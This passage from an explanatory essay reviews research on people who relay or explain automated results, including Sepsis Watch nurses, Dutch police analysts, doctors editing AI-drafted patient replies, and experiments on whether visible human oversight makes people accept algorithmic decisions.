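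Other things being equal, the odds that a participant would ask for clarification after one of these turns were 32 percent lower with a screen than with the student (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 52 percent). They were 41 percent lower when the participant knew about the chatbot (14 to 59 percent). Neither estimate is precise.

One participant, who thought the student was an ordinary stranger, asked her four times in a row to explain herself. When she announced out of nowhere that her grandfather was German, another participant, who knew about the chatbot, said "Okay cool" and went back to talking about books.

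On average, Cleverbot made a genuine attempt to clear up only about 22 percent of the misunderstandings that participants pointed out. When Cleverbot asked for clarification, participants tried to provide it about 84 percent of the time, and neither the screen nor the advance notice significantly changed that rate. So people tried hardest to reach an understanding when they were mistaken about where the words came from, but their efforts usually failed.

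A driver who believes that the clerk decides may waste her effort in the same way. The result also suggests that telling her the clerk doesn't decide could help, because participants who knew about the chatbot asked less. But small talk with a stranger is very different from a dispute over a nursing-home bill. Someone with $40,000 at stake may keep arguing with a person she knows is powerless, in the hope of reaching someone who can change the decision.

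The laboratory set-up may also have caused some of the awkwardness. The student typically took about five seconds to answer, because the researcher had to type the participant's words and wait for the chatbot. Gillespie and Corti (2016), in *The Body That Speaks*, warn that such delays can convey meaning, and that a speaker's body language can clash with the words she receives.

### What better chatbots would change

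The chatbots in these experiments were primitive. Cleverbot built its replies from earlier conversations with people on the internet. It had no consistent identity, so the researchers had to give it fixed answers to questions about its name, occupation and home town.

A current language model would rarely give the student anything so strange to say, so participants would probably feel more comfortable and have less reason to ask what she meant. The first study also suggests that having her speak the model's words would make less difference to how human they seemed, since she did not make words written by a person seem any more human.

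Experiments with a human source are probably a better guide to whether people would notice the arrangement. Gillespie and Corti describe one in which 40 people chatted with a man who was either speaking for himself or repeating someone else's words. The participants who heard someone else's words did not notice.

In another experiment, 72 people in small groups spent 20 minutes interviewing either a 12-year-old boy or a 37-year-old professor. In some interviews, the boy was repeating the professor's words or the professor was repeating the boy's. The vast majority of participants still believed that the person in front of them was speaking for himself. This suggests that people are also unlikely to notice when an adult is repeating the words of a fluent language model.

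*Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot* studied how people handle misunderstandings when they talk to a language model directly. Thirty-two Hungarian speakers each had three conversations with it in English, on three consecutive days. They handled misunderstandings differently as they revised their ideas about what they and the chatbot both knew. No human spoke the model's words, so the study did not test relays, but it suggests that Corti and Gillespie's figures, which come from a single ten-minute meeting, may not apply to people who call regularly.

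### Professionals who don't mention the model

A person can relay a language model's words without an earpiece. For example, a therapist on a video call could type what her client says into a chatbot and read out the replies as if they were her own. The client would see her face and might take her pauses for thought. If he behaved like the participants in the experiments, he would assume the words were hers.

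Unlike the motor-vehicle clerk, she is free to say something else. If she disagrees with the model's suggestion that the client stop speaking to his brother, she can leave it out. She passes the fixed-output test, so the client is right to think that a human is in the loop, but he is wrong about whose words he is hearing. This may affect what he says in return. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that people may disclose more to a system that seems human.

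Her influence depends on her continuing to judge the suggestions, and she may be tempted to stop. Gillespie and Corti's trained speakers reported that long conversations were easy to keep up because they didn't have to think about what to say. A tired therapist at the end of the day might find the same and read out whatever appears. She would then be a relay, even though she still had the authority to disagree.

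Milgram had wondered about an arrangement in which several experts would offer suggestions and the speaker would choose among them. A therapist who used a chatbot this way would be more than a relay, because her client would hear only the suggestions she picked.

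## Translating and explaining a result

A therapist who picks among a chatbot's suggestions is a translator, because she chooses what her client hears. A loudspeaker could replace someone who relays a result exactly, but two good translators may give the same person quite different accounts of it.

### One risk score told three ways

Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, estimates how likely emergency patients are to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within the next four hours. Its developers describe it in Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), *The Human Body is a Black Box*. The program shows patients in red if their score is above 60 percent, but only about 20 percent of those patients had sepsis or went on to develop it. A score of 65 percent therefore doesn't mean a 65 percent chance of sepsis.

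Suppose a man with a cough and a fever scores 65 percent. Suppose also that 2 percent of all patients in the department develop sepsis over the same period. At Duke the nurses report scores to doctors, but imagine that a nurse tells the man himself. She could put it in any of these ways:

1. "Your sepsis score is 65 percent, which is high."
2. "The computer has flagged you for sepsis. About four in five people it flags don't have it, but your risk is still about ten times the average here, so we'd like to test your blood."
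3. "We'd like to take some blood, just to be on the safe side."

| Version | Score | Uncertainty | Base rate | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | Left out | Left out | None |
| 2 | Dropped | Added (four in five flagged patients don't have sepsis) | Added (ten times the average) | Added (a blood test) |
| 3 | Dropped | Left out | Left out | Added (a blood test) |

The first version is the closest to relaying the result, and it may mislead the patient the most. He will probably take 65 percent as his chance of having sepsis, which is about three times too high. The nurse can give the second version only by knowing two figures that aren't part of the score. The third is true and kind, but if he hates needles he may refuse the test without knowing that his risk is unusual.

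The program did not recommend a blood test in any of these cases. The nurse can't change the score, but the man decides whether to give blood, and his decision may depend on which version he hears.

Developers do some of the translating before anyone explains a result. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the developers replaced a continuous score with coloured categories so that nurses would have less to take in. A patient who scores 61 and one who scores 95 both appear in red.

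### Dutch police and the crime map

Translators can also end up steering an organisation. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes how this happened at a police station in a large Dutch city. Waardenburg spent 565 hours over 31 months observing the station's intelligence officers, a department of about 15 people. She also published the study with Huysman and Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

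The Dutch police had built a program called the Crime Anticipation System, or CAS. It divided the country into small squares, predicted where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were most likely in the coming week, and showed the predictions as coloured squares on a map. The station's managers, who decided where to send patrols, never really looked at the map and asked the intelligence officers for a weekly overview instead. Until then, these officers had done low-status work in a back office, searching databases for colleagues.

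At first, the officers passed on every prediction. To make the weekly list, an officer had to select a timeframe from a drop-down menu 168 times and type out each prediction that appeared. The officers assumed that the managers knew what the predictions were based on, but the managers found the lists too long and vague to use. One said that they were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad.

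#### Why a square turns red

CAS's developers wanted the intelligence officers to add context, such as who might be behind the burglaries. The officers first wanted to know why a square had turned red, because the right response depended on the reason. One of them, whom Waardenburg calls Fred, explained that he could suggest more patrols if a prediction was based on past burglaries. If it was based on demographic data, such as signs that the residents had money, he thought the police should warn them and get them to improve their locks.

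The developers showed the officers which variables CAS used, but not which ones mattered most for a given square. They said the mathematical reasoning was probably too complex for human reasoning.

Waardenburg concludes that the officers faced an impassable boundary, but the mathematics alone doesn't explain it. CAS used logistic regression, a fairly simple method that multiplies each variable (CAS had 47) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone with the weights can work out which variables contributed most to a particular prediction, and one officer said that even a top three would be something. A list like that could have given Fred a good idea of whether a red square was due to past crimes or demographics, though it wouldn't have shown what was causing the burglaries, and overlapping variables can make the weights hard to interpret. The developers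 worked in a different building and met the officers about twice a year, which may have mattered as much as the method.

#### From interpreting to replacing

The officers couldn't get the program's reasons for its predictions, so they looked for their own by searching police reports and asking patrol officers about the locks, houses and street lighting in the predicted areas. They also cut the list from an average of 28 timeframes to five and from 56 locations to two. They deleted the burglary prediction for any area that had had no burglaries the week before, and added remarks to the predictions they kept, for example that an area had mainly student houses or outdated locks.

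One manager had told the officers that the predictions would make more sense if they "dared to add suspects", so they began naming people who had been active in the area before. CAS's developers had deliberately left out data about individuals to prevent profiling. The officers added such data by hand, so a man's name could appear beside a prediction that the program had made without any information about him.

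The managers liked the new version and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. The station also won a national award after burglaries fell by 47 percent in a year. The managers credited the drop largely to the algorithm, but Waardenburg is rightly more cautious, since burglars may have moved on to easier crimes.

Meanwhile, the officers were losing faith in CAS. They had worked out that it seemed to date each burglary to the earliest time it could have happened. If a family was out from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., the program would record the burglary at 8 a.m., which would explain why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. The developers defended their method as the only scientifically proven one.

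The officers then had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that contained no learning algorithm and averaged over the whole period. They began to base their advice on this tool and their own judgement, and used CAS only as a check, if at all. They considered their own times "more explainable", which doesn't show that those times were more accurate.

The managers didn't notice the change. The advice, such as testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights, now came on a single slide that gave no source. The head of the intelligence department had told his staff not to bother managers with which tools they used. The managers looked at their phones during the presentations and then usually did what the slide recommended.

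The intelligence officers still had no formal authority over patrols, but an officer's opinion could now determine which street the police went to, regardless of what CAS predicted. Any manager who thought he was still following the algorithm was seeing a kind of faux automation, because he credited a machine with work that people were doing.

This was one station, and its managers were unusually uninterested in where their advice came from. But Waardenburg attended regional and national meetings of intelligence officers, and near the end of her fieldwork the officers there also stressed the need to replace the predictions.

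### The nurses who phoned about sepsis

In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins studied how nurses at Duke fitted Sepsis Watch into the hospital. These nurses had less freedom to replace a result, because they passed it to doctors who had their own view of the patient.

An earlier warning system at Duke had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86 percent of its notifications. For Sepsis Watch, the hospital therefore had rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients around the hospital, pass the program's results to the doctors. The nurses monitored the scores on an iPad and had to phone the emergency doctor in charge about every patient marked red or black. Black meant that the patient already met the criteria for sepsis. The rules barred the nurses from diagnosing or treating sepsis themselves, so formally their role was little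 more than passing on results.

A nurse had to ring a senior doctor she might never have met about a patient she had not seen, which reversed the usual chain of command. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2020) reports that one nurse's first reaction was "Are you kidding me?" Elish and Watkins describe the nurses' efforts to make the arrangement work as "repair work", which included a good deal of emotional labour. They argue that such work often goes unseen and undervalued.

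Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. One nurse described how she made a call. She would ask how the doctor was, name the patient and his bed, and say he had come up as high risk. Then she would mention that he had come in with a cough and had already had antibiotics and a lactate test (a blood test used in checking for sepsis), and ask, "Are you thinking sepsis?" She included the details to show that she had looked at his chart and that this was not "a cold call". The developers had not planned for nurses to review charts before phoning. According to Sendak and colleagues, the nurses started doing it themselves.

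The nurses also chose when to call. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided phoning just before a shift change and sometimes waited for more information to appear in a patient's record. Hao reports that they decided to make only one call a day. They can't have kept to this strictly if the warnings were to be of much use, because the program predicts only four hours ahead. Sandhu and colleagues mention grouping but no daily limit. Even a short wait uses up some of the early warning the program was supposed to provide. The hospital had told the nurses whom to call about, but the nurses had come to influence when a doctor heard about a patient's risk and what else the doctor heard with it.

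The doctors still made the diagnosis. One nurse said that if a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, she didn't argue, because the doctor knew the patient and she was only looking at a screen. Yet some doctors reported that after a call they watched a patient more closely or ordered tests sooner, although they didn't trust the alert. Early on, some also feared a malpractice suit if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

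Hospital managers believed that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care. According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wonder how much of the improvement was due to the alerts and how much to nurses regularly reminding doctors about sepsis. One doctor told Sandhu and colleagues about becoming "very cognizant of sepsis" and imagining the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs, looking down. To separate the two effects, a hospital could have some nurses phone with reminders but no scores.

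The interviews can't settle this, and they may make the program look better than it was. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop it, and several of the researchers were among its inventors. The doctors were noticeably less enthusiastic than the nurses, and one complained that every call disrupted the work and that the calls often contained nothing new. Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctors had already ruled out sepsis or begun treating it.

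### Doctors who edit a chatbot's draft

Some people who explain automated results start from text written by software instead of a score. For example, when a patient sends a message through a hospital's website, software can now draft the reply, which a doctor may edit, send or throw away.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) includes an AI-generated draft reply to a patient whose knee pain had improved on its own but who also had elbow pain. The draft expressed pleasure that the knee had improved, mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy for the elbow, and left the decision for an appointment. It was 103 words long, compared with 59 for the doctor's own reply.

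The study covered 10,679 replies. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading, saved no time on replying and sent longer messages. In the examples, they kept the machine's pleasantries and changed the substance, the reverse of the division of labour one might expect. A patient who feels comforted by the opening lines may therefore be responding to words that the machine wrote and her doctor left in.

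The draft about the elbow ended with a notice that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named person. Because the notice was already in the draft, a doctor who pressed "send" without reading anything would have sent the same notice. Even when it is true, the patient can't tell from it whether the doctor rewrote the medical advice or only corrected the punctuation.

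Doctors don't seem to be sending every AI-drafted reply they are given. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such replies from 2023 to 2025. In trials with real patients, doctors used few of the drafts, and nearly all of the ones they used needed editing.

But a doctor can edit a draft and still miss a mistake in it, for example by shortening a paragraph and leaving in the wrong dose. The drafts in these early studies often had mistakes. In one study described in the systematic review, eye specialists judged between 54 and 90 percent of GPT-4's replies to patient messages appropriate. Most of the rest gave bad recommendations or had wrong or missing information. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones should make fewer such errors, but a doctor who rarely finds mistakes may stop looking for them.

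Research on medical notes gives some idea of what checking can achieve. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. An otherwise accurate draft that omits a drug interaction contains no wrong sentence for the doctor to correct. Researchers could measure this directly by planting errors and omissions in drafts and counting how many reach the patient.

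### Reasons found after the fact

A doctor can judge a draft by reading it, but a Sepsis Watch nurse had only a colour and a chart. The program gave no reasons for its scores, and doctors sometimes asked her why it had flagged their patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, says in WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

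Some people made up their own explanations. One nurse wrongly believed that the program searched medical records for keywords. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. The developers changed their training and documentation after hearing about the nurses' experiences.

Reading the chart let the nurses give doctors a reason to suspect sepsis that they could check, such as a fever and a high lactate reading. But something else may have triggered the alert. The reason to suspect sepsis and the reason for the alert are easy to confuse over the phone, especially if the doctor has just asked why the patient is in red.

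Her search can also make a false alarm more convincing. About 80 of every 100 patients in red won't develop sepsis, but most emergency patients have something abnormal in their charts, so a nurse looking for support for the alert will probably find some for many of those 80. Her findings would be more informative if she also told the doctor whenever she found nothing.

Sendak and colleagues argue that doctors don't need to know how the program reached its score. Doctors already rely on laboratory tests whose workings they don't fully understand, because they know how often the tests are wrong. Nobody fully understands how sepsis develops either. On this view, a doctor must be able to justify the decision to treat but doesn't have to explain the score that prompted it.

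This argument is convincing for a doctor who knows the program's record and can examine the patient. A nurse could serve that doctor well by telling him that she doesn't know why the program flagged the patient, that about one in five flagged patients has sepsis, and what she saw in the chart. The argument is much weaker without a known record or a patient to examine. Frances Walter's family could not have checked a predicted discharge date in this way, because they had neither the algorithm's error rate nor its report.

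Even a nurse at the bedside may be unable to make sense of an alert that is too vague. UC Davis Health in California gave some cancer patients a chest sensor that tracked their vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that it flagged changes without giving specifics and that she often followed up on alarms without finding anything.

### Why a person's reasons seem clearer

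Patients may not press doctors for reasons the way doctors pressed the nurses, partly because patients think they already know how doctors decide. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether people overestimate their understanding of human decisions more than their understanding of algorithmic ones.

About 400 people took part in each of three experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist diagnosing arthritis from scans. Others read about an algorithm doing the same job. All participants rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know.

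| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

In all three experiments, having to explain the process lowered ratings for the human more than ratings for the algorithm. Most of the human's lead disappeared, although the recruiter kept a 0.8-point advantage. Some of that advantage may reflect real understanding, since most people know more about judging a stranger in an interview than about reading a scan.

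Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person makes it in much the same way. A further experiment with 400 people supports this. The researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. Having to explain the judge's process lowered participants' confidence in their understanding of the judge by 1.38 points if they had been told the task was easy, and by 0.48 points if they had been told it was difficult. What they were told made no significant difference to their confidence about the algorithm.

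In another experiment, some participants first described how they differed from a radiologist. Their overconfidence about the radiologist then fell from 1.06 points to 0.36, while their overconfidence about the algorithm didn't change significantly.

None of these participants heard a person explain a machine's result, so applying the findings to translators is an extrapolation, though it seems plausible. A patient who hears a nurse connect an alert to his fever can easily imagine reasoning that way himself, and may conclude that he understands the alert. He would then be attributing the nurse's reasoning, or his own, to a program that may have worked differently.

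Bonezzi and colleagues also ask whether the public holds algorithms to an unfair standard, given that judges and doctors often can't explain their decisions either. They have a point, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. A doctor who says a high lactate reading made her suspect sepsis may have reacted instead to how ill the patient looked.

Still, the patient can act on the doctor's answer. If the laboratory reports that it mixed up the samples, the doctor can reconsider and perhaps call off the treatment. But if a nurse has only guessed that the same reading caused an alert, correcting the reading may leave the patient marked red, because the program had flagged him for something else.

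A wrong guess can also lead people to fix the wrong thing. Suppose the clerk at the letting agency tells the delivery driver that the program probably marked her down for being self-employed. She may spend a week getting a letter from her regular client to prove the work is secure. The program has no field for the letter, so her score will still be 48.

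## Whether a visible human makes people accept an automated result

The delivery driver might take her refusal better from a clerk than from a web page, even if the clerk explains it wrongly. Many organisations and lawmakers assume that people accept automated results more readily when a person is involved. Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo makes the same point in the title of a 2021 paper on an online experiment about public trust in AI, *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*.

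Other experiments had mixed results on how much this assurance matters. In several, human involvement made people more willing to accept a result. In others it made little difference, and in one, human supervision made an AI's work less credible. In most of these experiments, participants never saw a human and only read that one was involved, so the results are mainly about what people believe about a human's part in a decision, whether or not the belief is true.

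### Overseers in government and in companies

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked people on Mechanical Turk how legitimate they found various government decisions. One group of 294 rated decisions by a computer program, and another group of 305 rated the same kinds of decisions by officials. Each person read 30 short descriptions and used a slider running from −100 to +100 to show how much they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

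The descriptions varied at random. The decision might be which potholes to fix, which schools get money, where the police patrol, which health services a patient receives or who gets parole. The share of decisions that had turned out to be wrong ranged from 10 to 50 percent. If a program made the decision, the description also said whether the organisation had hired a professional to oversee it, had only notified citizens about the program, or had done neither.

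| Who decided | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional overseeing it | 8.9 |
| Program, with citizens notified | −3.9 |
| Program, with neither | −26.4 |
| Officials | −8.7 |

With the other details held constant, a professional overseer added 11.1 points compared with notifying citizens. Each ten-percentage-point increase in mistakes subtracted 10.8 points, so having an overseer had about the same effect as reducing mistakes by ten percentage points.

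Yet the overseer in these descriptions didn't prevent any errors, because the error rate varied independently of whether there was an overseer. Respondents saw a program that wrongly denied care to 30 percent of patients as more legitimate when a professional oversaw it, although the professional was apparently letting those errors through. Some respondents may have assumed that the organisation had hired the professional because of the errors and that there would be fewer in future.

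The overseer made almost no difference for decisions about potholes (2.3 points) but a large one for police patrols (16.8) and parole (19.0). The 35-point gap between the best and worst versions of the program probably overstates the effect of oversight, because respondents were told outright that the worst version had no notice and no oversight, which a real agency would be unlikely to announce.

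Whether a program or officials decided made little difference overall, since the program's three averages together come to about −7. The source of the data mattered more. Using people's online browsing instead of information gathered for the purpose lowered the rating by 8.3 points for a program and by 22.8 for officials. (The article's introduction reports no effect of the data source, but its own regressions show one.)

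An overseer helped companies much less. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) used the same method for automated decisions about adverts, music, online videos, job applicants and insurance claims, in nine surveys of 384 to 538 respondents each. In the survey that varied only the type of decision and the safeguard, decisions with a professional overseer scored 6.5 points lower than decisions where the company only gave notice that a program had made them. In the other three surveys that compared safeguards, decisions with an overseer scored between 2.8 points lower and 0.3 points higher, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

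Letting people appeal to a review board worked better, especially for bad outcomes such as an unpaid insurance claim. Scores for bad outcomes averaged −4.1 when the description mentioned no safeguard and 17.9 when it mentioned an appeal. Scores for good outcomes barely changed (33.2 and 35.8), which makes sense because people have little reason to appeal a decision in their favor, such as being hired. The averages come from different surveys, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the respondents.

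It isn't clear why overseers helped governments and not companies. The government descriptions stated that many decisions were wrong, which gave the overseer an obvious job, while the company descriptions included no error rate. People may also suspect that a professional paid by a company will protect its interests. Neither set of descriptions stated whether the overseer could change anything.

### Investment advice from a bank

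*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured what people did when money was at stake, whereas respondents on Mechanical Turk lose nothing by calling a decision legitimate. The researchers worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans to strangers.

The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73 percent of the time. They then had 27 of the bank's advisers each assess ten loans, once alone and once after seeing the AI's risk rating. The advisers had the final say, and their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70 percent of cases. By the fixed-output test they were in the loop, because another adviser could see the same rating and give different advice.

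In the autumn of 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two of the bank's branches. The researchers excluded seven who had given the same answers for every loan, leaving 130 in the analysis. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. They made their choices, received advice on every loan, and then chose again. At least a tenth of the participants, chosen by lottery, were paid according to one of their decisions.

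The researchers randomly divided the customers into three groups:

- 45 customers learned that their advice came from an AI.
- 42 customers learned that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI and had made the final decision.
- 43 customers got the same advice as the 42, but heard only about the manager and not about the AI.

None of them met the manager. They read a description of the adviser and then saw the advice on a screen, under a label such as "Your AI advisor".

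The AI and the bankers had given identical advice on four of the ten loans. On those loans, customers who thought the advice came from a manager working with an AI followed it in 79.2 percent of their final decisions, compared with 68.3 percent for those who thought it came from the AI alone. Yang and colleagues also analyzed all ten loans, adjusting for differences in the advice and for other factors, such as the customers' ages and first choices. In that analysis, the manager's involvement increased the share of decisions that followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points.

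| Comparison | Difference in following the advice (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Manager with AI, compared with AI alone | +15.5 | 4.6 |
| The same, for riskier loans | +21.3 | 6.0 |
| The same, for less risky loans | +9.4 | 6.2 |
| Manager with AI, compared with manager only (AI not mentioned) | −5.4 | 3.7 |
| Later online experiment: banker with AI, compared with AI alone | +7.1 | 3.0 |

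This is good evidence of an effect, but its size is uncertain. The main comparison involves only 87 people, and its standard error gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 25 points.

Both groups read that their adviser was there to help them, but only the manager's group read that the manager's commission gave "no incentive to mislead you". Some of the 15.5 points could therefore come from this reassurance about financial interests, which the bank could have given about its AI too.

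#### Did people think the advice was better?

Yang and colleagues interpret the result using the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion, in which people can be persuaded by a "central route", weighing the quality of what they hear, or a "peripheral route", responding to cues such as how they feel about its source. A customer who reasons that a banker will correct the AI's mistakes is using the central route, while one who simply feels more at ease with a banker is using the peripheral route.

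Customers who heard only about the manager followed the advice slightly more than those who also heard about the AI, by 5.4 points, although this could be chance. Given the standard error, any advantage from mentioning the AI as well was probably no more than about 2 points. This counts against one central-route explanation, that customers valued having two advisers who could make up for each other's weaknesses, because they should then have followed the advice more when they heard about both.

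That still leaves a simpler possibility, which is that customers thought a banker gave better advice than a machine. The researchers tested this in the summer of 2024 with 100 German speakers recruited online, 87 of whom they included in the analysis. The loans were the same as before, but this time everyone received identical advice, with descriptions of similar length, and learned that it was correct in about 70 percent of cases. The only intended difference was whether it came from an AI or from a banker who had worked with one. (In fact everyone got the bankers' advice, so the AI group was experiencing a mild form of faux automation.)

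Before learning who their adviser was, participants estimated how accurate a banker, an AI and a banker with an AI would be. They expected the AI to be right about 70 percent of the time and the banker less often. But they followed the advice in 71 percent of decisions when a banker was involved, compared with 65 percent when the AI advised alone. After adjustments, including for what they had expected of each source, the difference was 7.1 percentage points. So participants don't seem to have favored the banker because they thought bankers make better predictions.

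Yang and colleagues then looked for what did explain the banker's effect. At the end of the online experiment, participants rated their trust in the adviser's competence ("cognitive trust"), their comfort in relying on the adviser ("emotional trust"), their disappointment in its accuracy, their own sense of control and who was responsible for the decisions. Only emotional trust fitted the pattern the researchers were looking for, in which the banker raised it more among participants who had been unsure of their first choices, and participants with more of it followed the advice more. Among the unsure participants, the researchers attribute 4.0 points of the banker's effect to emotional trust (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.6). They conclude that the human acts mainly as a peripheral cue.

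The evidence that the banker did not make people expect better predictions is more convincing than the evidence that the banker raised emotional trust. On average, emotional trust was 0.31 points higher with the banker and cognitive trust was 0.34 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Answers to the three questions about cognitive trust were also so inconsistent with one another that the researchers dropped one question, and such a weak measure could easily miss a real effect.

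Participants also answered these questions after making their final choices, so some may have reported trusting the adviser because they had just followed the advice. When the researchers accounted for emotional trust, the banker's effect fell only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, which leaves most of it unexplained.

The results for risky loans don't settle the question either. Yang and colleagues expected uncertainty to push people towards the peripheral route, and in the field experiment the banker did seem to matter more for riskier loans (21.3 points, against 9.4 for less risky ones). But judging by the standard errors, that difference could be due to chance. Customers who wanted somebody competent to check the AI's work would also care most about the check when the loan was risky.

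### When supervision doesn't help

Human supervision can also make advice seem less credible. *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), in *Psychology and Marketing*, describes two experiments on investment research written by AI. In one, all participants read the same report. Some were told that a human had written it, and others that it came from a "black-box" AI, a "glass-box" AI or an AI under human supervision. Participants found the human-supervised AI the least credible source, but the label had only small effects on how credible the report seemed and none on what they invested.

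The other experiment compared five possible reasons a source might seem credible. The most important was the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it". This suggests why supervision could backfire. From the word "supervised", a reader learns that the AI needed watching, but not who watched it, how carefully, or whether they read this particular report.

The bank's description answered many of those questions. In it, a manager from the customer's own bank combined the AI's assessment with personal expertise, could disagree with the AI and always made the final decision. Both experiments concerned investments, so the difference in what people were told about the human is a plausible reason for the different results, although the participants and materials also differed.

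#### A civil servant who decides

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also think that the human's role matters. They recruited 223 people online and told them about a city that uses AI to look for illegal holiday rentals, a scenario based on a system Amsterdam had proposed. In one version, the AI assessed a reported property, and its result determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the other, the AI only flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the letter.

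Participants judged the process 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. They also rated the decision-maker higher on ability, integrity and benevolence. The civil servant's involvement accounted for about 32, 24 and 18 percent of the variation in these ratings, respectively. These are large effects for a change of a few sentences, though participants were judging an imaginary case with no consequences for them.

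Two earlier experiments, one by Wang and colleagues and one by some of the same researchers, had found no significant difference in perceived fairness between AI alone and AI with a human. The humans in those experiments only supervised the AI, checking either every decision or only those where it was unsure. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their experiment found a difference because the civil servant made the decision, but they can't confirm this because they didn't test a version where the civil servant only supervised. Their explanation would fit the credibility experiment and the surveys about companies, but not the surveys about government, where people welcomed a professional who only oversaw the program.

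### Good news and bad news

In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) ran ten studies comparing how customers react when a person or an algorithm accepts or rejects them. Customers reacted more positively to being accepted by a person than by an algorithm, but the difference was smaller after a rejection. Most of the relays described so far deliver refusals, such as the motor-vehicle clerk and the people Holly Hennessy reached about her mother's care, so a human voice may do less to make these results acceptable than an organisation might hope.

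Rejected customers are equally unhappy whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, works. Many managers expect otherwise. Puntoni says companies often tell him they are reluctant to let algorithms decide because of what might happen when things go wrong.

Yalcin and colleagues attribute the difference to how people protect their self-esteem. Someone whose application succeeds likes to credit her own merits, and finds this easier if a person made the decision. Someone who fails wants to blame the decision-maker, and can do so whether it is a person or a machine. Participants didn't find an algorithm's approval more flattering than a person's, even though people expect algorithms to be objective.

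In one of the studies, participants applied to join a country club, which accepted all of them. Those told that a person called Sam had reviewed their application felt better about the club than those told that a plain algorithm had. But participants felt about as positive when the reviewer was an algorithm presented as a cartoon character, also called Sam, as when it was a person. A company that only wants customers to feel good about being accepted may not need to employ a person.

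The researchers also warn that employees must take an active part, rather than only observe an algorithm, if a company wants better reactions. Together with the surveys about companies, this suggests that a person who only announces a refusal does little to improve how people react to it, while a chance to appeal may do more. The comparison is loose, because Yalcin and colleagues asked people how they felt about decisions on their own applications, whereas Martin and Waldman asked about decisions affecting someone else.

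### Explaining the effect

The most widely supported explanation is that people want someone competent to have checked the result. It was the main explanation in the 2026 credibility experiments, and it fits Yurrita and colleagues' finding that people who thought the decision-maker was more capable also thought the process was fairer. The bank's online experiment seems to contradict it, because participants didn't expect the banker to be more accurate than the AI.

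A check can be worth having even if it doesn't improve average accuracy. Suppose two advisers are each right about seven loans in ten, but one occasionally recommends lending to somebody with no income. A customer may prefer the other because she trusts that adviser to reject absurd recommendations. A researcher could detect this preference by asking participants how bad they expect each adviser's worst mistakes to be. Asking only how often each adviser is right would not reveal it.

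Another explanation, from earlier research that Yurrita and colleagues mention, is that people prefer human decision-makers partly because they believe humans are easier to persuade. The driver who pleaded with the motor-vehicle clerk hoped to persuade a human, and a right of appeal gives people a formal way to try. That may be why appeals made bad outcomes seem so much more legitimate.

This hope can't explain the results at the bank, where customers had no way to speak to the manager and no reason to, because they were free to ignore the advice. It also fits poorly with the studies of acceptance and rejection. If people preferred human decision-makers mainly because they could argue with them, the preference should be strongest after a refusal, but Yalcin and colleagues found that it was weaker then. The hope may matter more while a decision is still open.

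Yang and colleagues' explanation is closest to warmth. They suggest that a human adviser reassures people, shares the blame if things go wrong and puts some social pressure on them to follow the advice. Their online experiment found some support for reassurance, but the banker's presence did not significantly change whether participants thought the adviser shared responsibility for the decisions.

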